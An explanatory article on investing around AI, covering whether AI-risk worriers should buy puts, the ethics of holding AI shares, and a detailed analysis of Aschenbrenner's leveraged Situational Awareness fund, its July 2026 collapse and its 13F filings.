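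### How AI could succeed and the shares still fail

AI could transform the economy without enriching the shareholders of AI companies. If several labs sell similar models, competition will push down prices and customers will get most of the benefit. Investors who worry about this tend to invest in things they expect to stay scarce, such as chips, electricity or raw materials, or buy the whole market, which includes many of the customers. Dai's coal shares show how easily a bet on scarcity can go wrong. Buying the whole market works only if the gains reach companies with publicly traded shares, rather than consumers or start-ups.

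Higher interest rates are another danger. If the rate at which investors discount profits rises from 5% to 15%, a profit due in ten years is worth about 60% less today. If AI also makes that profit ten times as large, it is worth about four times as much as before. A company whose profits don't grow has nothing to offset the fall. Most of the LessWrong investors expected growth to outweigh higher rates for the market as a whole, but the result for a single company depends on how much of the growth it captures and how soon.

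AI stocks can also crash on the way to AGI. Nvidia's shares more than halved in 2018 and again in 2022. In 2024 an investor on the Effective Altruism Forum used option prices to estimate a 15% chance that they would halve within a year, though another method using the same market gave about 5%. Someone who holds the shares as insurance against losing her job to AI can accept a crash caused by disappointing AI progress, since her job is then safer. But if the shares crash during a recession, she could lose both her job and her savings.

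### Should people who fear doom bet against the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly challenged people who expect an AI catastrophe to bet on one. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay off only if the market falls very far, and keeping the rest of one's money in shares. He argues that most disasters would frighten investors well before they killed everyone, which would leave time to cash in the options. He suspects that worriers don't buy them because, deep down, they don't expect a catastrophe. He doesn't count owning Nvidia shares as a test of belief, since the owner can be wrong about AI and still earn a normal return.

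The journalist Tom Chivers, quoted on Marginal Revolution, expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it kills everyone. Put options would expire worthless in the first case, and nobody would be alive to use the payout in the second. They help only if AI does visible damage, shares crash and money still matters afterwards. An investor who doesn't know when that might happen has to keep buying them. If she spends $10,000 a year and the crash comes after ten years, she needs a payout of more than $100,000 to make a profit. A fund that bets on market volatility, which is another kind of crash insurance, lost about 90% of its value in five years.

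In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) observes that the investment tips he received from people worried about AI safety were mostly bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off. These people expect AI to become extremely powerful, which matters more to an investor than whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 85%. Cowen's challenge is fair to anyone who expects a slow, visible catastrophe, but owning shares is consistent with expecting a boom that might end suddenly, and we can infer little about the sincerity of people who expect that from their not buying puts.

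### Is it wrong to buy?

Some people who fear AGI think it is wrong to profit from the companies that build it. A small investor's purchase has little direct effect on those companies. Someone who buys existing Google shares pays the previous owner, and Google can fund its AI work without that money. A higher share price does make it cheaper for Google to pay employees in shares, but one person's savings barely move the price. Money spent on newly issued shares, however, goes to the company. Anthropic itself sold 956 million of the 980 million shares in its main offering, so it received nearly all of the money.

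Several people in these discussions worried more that owning AI shares would influence the owner's behavior. Someone who advocates strict regulation or a pause in AI development may hesitate if success would halve her savings. Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic on moral grounds and says he doesn't regret it, partly because he struggles to find causes that he is confident would do more good than harm with the money.

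Donors who keep their AI stocks reply that selling could cost their causes a lot of money. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would beat the market about tenfold, and the extra money could pay for safety research. Critics answer that the money might arrive only months before a catastrophe, too late to help. The LessWrong host also proposed a fund that would buy shares from safety researchers already at the labs, so that they could call for a halt without losing their savings. He noted that employers often forbid staff to hedge their shares, which could make such a fund hard to set up.

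## What happened to the fund that bet on AGI?

The best-known attempt to profit from AGI is Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner started in 2024, having never managed money professionally. His argument with Basil Halperin had led to the 2023 essay on interest rates, which thanks him for comments. He later worked at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, an account he disputes. That June he published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, predicting AGI within a few years.

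### From "AGI soon" to memory chips

Aschenbrenner bet that more powerful AI would create enormous demand for chips, memory, data centres and energy, according to CTech's *25-year-old AI investor’s $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check*. Like Wei Dai's purchase of coal shares, this was a bet that supplies would stay scarce.

The fund started with about $225 million, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. It bought shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, in the memory makers SanDisk, Micron and SK Hynix, in the power supplier Bloom Energy, and in cryptocurrency miners that were converting their sites to AI. It also held private stakes, the largest in Anthropic. The Free Press reports that it shorted software companies such as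 Salesforce and Intuit because Aschenbrenner expected AI models to replace their products.

The fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that the fund had gained 1,000% in two years, including 270% in the first five months of 2026. Aschenbrenner then reported a 439% gain for the first half of the year. The two 2026 figures imply a gain of about 46% in June alone (5.39 / 3.70 − 1), which would be hard to achieve without borrowed money.

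### How the fund lost two-thirds of its value in a month

In the second half of July, most of the AI stocks Aschenbrenner favoured fell by more than 30%, while the software stocks he had shorted rose by a similar amount. The market as a whole was fairly steady over the summer (杨, *城堡证券：Situational组合敞口已削减超80%，旗舰基金7月回报创4年最佳*). On 24 July Aschenbrenner told investors that the fall looked like "a particularly good time to add funds" (AsiaOne, *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown*, 2026), but within a week he had to sell.

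Stanciuc puts the fund's leverage at roughly four to one but doesn't define the ratio. Suppose it means the value of the holdings divided by the investors' own money. For every $100 from investors, the fund then borrows $300 and buys $400 of stocks. The debt stays the same when the stocks fall, so the investors bear the whole loss:

| Fall in the stocks | Value of the stocks | Debt | Investors' money left | Investors' loss |
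|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400 | $300 | $100 | 0% |
| 5% | $380 | $300 | $80 | 20% |
| 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 | 40% |
| 16.75% | $333 | $300 | $33 | 67% |
| 25% | $300 | $300 | $0 | 100% |

Some people define leverage as debt divided by the investors' money. By that definition, four-to-one leverage means holding $500 of stocks for every $100 from investors, so a 13.4% fall in the stocks would lose investors 67% of their money.

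Falling prices also raise leverage. After a 10% fall, the fund in the table has $360 of stocks and $60 of its own money, a ratio of six to one. To get back to four to one, it must sell $120 of stocks, a third of its holdings. Banks force such sales through margin calls, which are demands for more collateral, and the sales can push prices down further.

The fund's overall leverage was probably lower than four to one. At that ratio, a 30% fall would have cost investors 120% of their money, even before the losses on software. A 67% loss suggests a ratio closer to two to one, although the fund may have cut its positions along the way. The higher figure may apply only to the listed stocks, since the private stakes were a separate part of the portfolio. *Auf Pump* (2026) puts the leverage at about three to one. Some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, according to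 NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, but the fund may not have borrowed that much.

On 29 July the fund began looking for buyers. Before the market opened the next day, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel had agreed to buy almost all of the fund's listed holdings, about $16 billion worth, at a discount. Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie (2026) put the discount at more than 10%, which alone would have cost the fund roughly $1.6 billion. According to 张, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, Aschenbrenner had also agreed overnight to sell Anthropic shares for $3.5 billion but backed out in the morning. AI stocks rebounded soon after Citadel took over the portfolio.

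In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility but compared the episode to a bank run and partly blamed short sellers for targeting his holdings. Figures from the data firm S3, reported by Hedgeweek, give limited support to his claim about short sellers. The number of shares sold short had risen during the year by 122% in T1 Energy and 98% in the data-centre company IREN, but had fallen by 10% in SanDisk.

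### Was it a $45 billion fund?

CNBC put the fund's peak assets at $45 billion, and NDTV's syndicated report gives the same amount for the start of July. The Financial Times reported more than $20 billion. Reuters reported $16 billion, but only for the listed stocks.

If a 67% loss left the fund with about $10 billion, investors had about $30 billion in it beforehand. The same loss would have left about $15 billion if they had started with $45 billion, and less than $7 billion if they had started with $20 billion. The $45 billion figure may therefore include assets bought with borrowed money, though none of the reports explains how it was calculated. If it does, investors lost closer to $20 billion than the widely repeated $35 billion.

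The 67% loss must be for the whole fund, although CTech, citing Reuters, applies it to the listed portfolio alone. Aschenbrenner also wrote in his letter that the fund was up about 80% for the year. That matches a 439% gain followed by a 67% loss, which would leave the fund at 5.39 × 0.33 ≈ 1.78 times its starting value, a gain of 78%.

### Why a 92% drop in reported holdings is not a 92% loss

Large fund managers in the United States have to disclose their US-listed long positions every quarter in a form called a 13F. Situational Awareness reported positions worth $20.24 billion at the end of June and $1.58 billion at the end of September, a drop of 92%. The fund was up 88.5% after fees for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, mistook the drop in reported positions for a 92%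 loss in the fund's value in 2026.

Most of the drop came from the sale to Citadel. If a fund sells $1 billion of shares at the market price and uses the money to repay a bank, its 13F total falls by $1 billion but its investors lose nothing. The form leaves out cash, short positions and private stakes, so the Anthropic shares appeared in neither total. It also omits debt, so one couldn't tell from the June figure how much of the $20.24 billion belonged to investors.

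Options, by contrast, inflate the total, because the form counts an option at the value of the underlying shares, as Beren (2026) explains in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*. The September filing listed call options on 1.4 million Bloom Energy shares at $389 million, or about $277 a share, though the options may have cost a small fraction of that. Such options made up about $1 billion of the $1.58 billion total. Options had also inflated the fund's 13F total a year earlier, when they made up 46% of the $4.14 billion reported, according to 13Radar's *Situational Awareness*. That total was nearly three times the size Fortune gave for the fund in early October 2025.

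### October and the plan to start again

The largest holding in the September filing was a $441 million stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI chips. In October investors became more worried about the valuations of AI companies and the cost of financing their data centres. SharonAI fell 58% that month, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. If Aschenbrenner held all of his SharonAI shares through October, he lost about $256 million on them, or 2.6% of a $10 billion fund. But nobody outside the fund knows whether he did, because a 13F shows only what a fund held on the last day of the quarter.

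In mid-November the fund managed more than $10 billion, most of it in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic went public later that month, and Aschenbrenner has since told investors that the fund is about 70% public and 30% private. Much of that shift came from reclassifying the fund's existing Anthropic shares as public. The fund still depends heavily on Anthropic, and he has said he may reduce the stake.

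In July Aschenbrenner promised to run the listed portfolio without leverage "while we draw the lessons from these developments". Four months later he was talking to banks and investors about "Situational Awareness 2.0", which would use leverage and might raise new money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, though nothing is final. The fund now has about 30 employees, up from eight in June, and is looking for a chief risk officer.

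### Was the thesis right and the leverage wrong?

The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* argues that borrowing caused the collapse, since companies are building the chips, data centres and power plants that Aschenbrenner predicted. Stanciuc blames leverage and a lack of diversification. Other funds' results support this explanation. Two technology investors with large AI holdings also lost money in July, but far less. Whale Rock's main fund fell 21.7% and an Altimeter fund fell 11%, according to 钛媒体's *对冲基金巨头7月遭受重创，AI股票大跌带来冲击*.

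Even a firm believer in the thesis should have borrowed less. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a portfolio of stocks it is approximately

leverage = expected annual return above the cost of borrowing / volatility²

If the stocks have a volatility of 60% a year, which is plausible for a few AI suppliers, four-to-one leverage makes sense under the Kelly criterion only for an investor who expects them to beat the cost of borrowing by 4 × 0.6² = 1.44, or 144 percentage points a year. An investor who expects them to beat it by 36 points should not borrow at all. Many investors bet less than the Kelly criterion implies because their estimates of future returns may be wrong.

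But anyone who blames leverage for the crash can't credit the thesis with all of the earlier gains. If the fund had kept its leverage at four to one through the first half of 2026, a rise of only about 52% in its portfolio would have produced a 439% return, since 1.52^4 is about 5.3. A 52% gain in six months would still be excellent, but much less astonishing than 439%. This calculation ignores borrowing costs and daily price swings, which would raise the required gain.

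Aschenbrenner expected software companies to suffer as well as data centres to be built, but software shares rose just when he needed them to fall. Suppliers' shares can also fall while demand for computing keeps growing, if investors have already paid for even faster growth. AI stocks dropped in October even though Micron's quarterly revenue had risen 379% in a year.

### Did the gains show that markets had underpriced AI?

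Some early investors probably still have a large profit. The reported returns imply the following values at the end of September for $100 invested at different times:

| Date of investment | Value of $100 at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2024 | about $560 |
| Start of 2026 | $189 |
| End of May 2026 | $51 |
| End of June 2026 | $35 |

For comparison, the S&P 500 rose about 55% between the end of 2023 and early December 2026. Aschenbrenner published his forecast before the boom in memory and power stocks, so it wasn't hindsight. If markets had fully priced in what his essay said, its readers shouldn't have been able to earn an excess return by buying the suppliers.

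Still, the fund's returns are weak evidence against the efficient-market hypothesis. Its holdings largely rose and fell together, so two years of returns amount to roughly one bet, and people are discussing this fund because that bet paid off so well. We also don't know what return would have been normal for the fund's risks, which included losing two-thirds of the money in a month. Some of the gains may have come from the fund's fame, since other investors studied its filings and bought what it had bought. Most of its money also arrived too late for the best returns. The original $225 million would have grown to about $3.6 billion by the end of June, a small part of the total on any of the estimates.

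The fund's record is even weaker evidence of whether investors underestimate AGI, because a fund with the same holdings and no opinion about AGI would have had the same results. Memory makers and power suppliers can profit from a data-centre boom whether or not anyone builds AGI, and the July and October selloffs were driven by concern about the cost of that boom.
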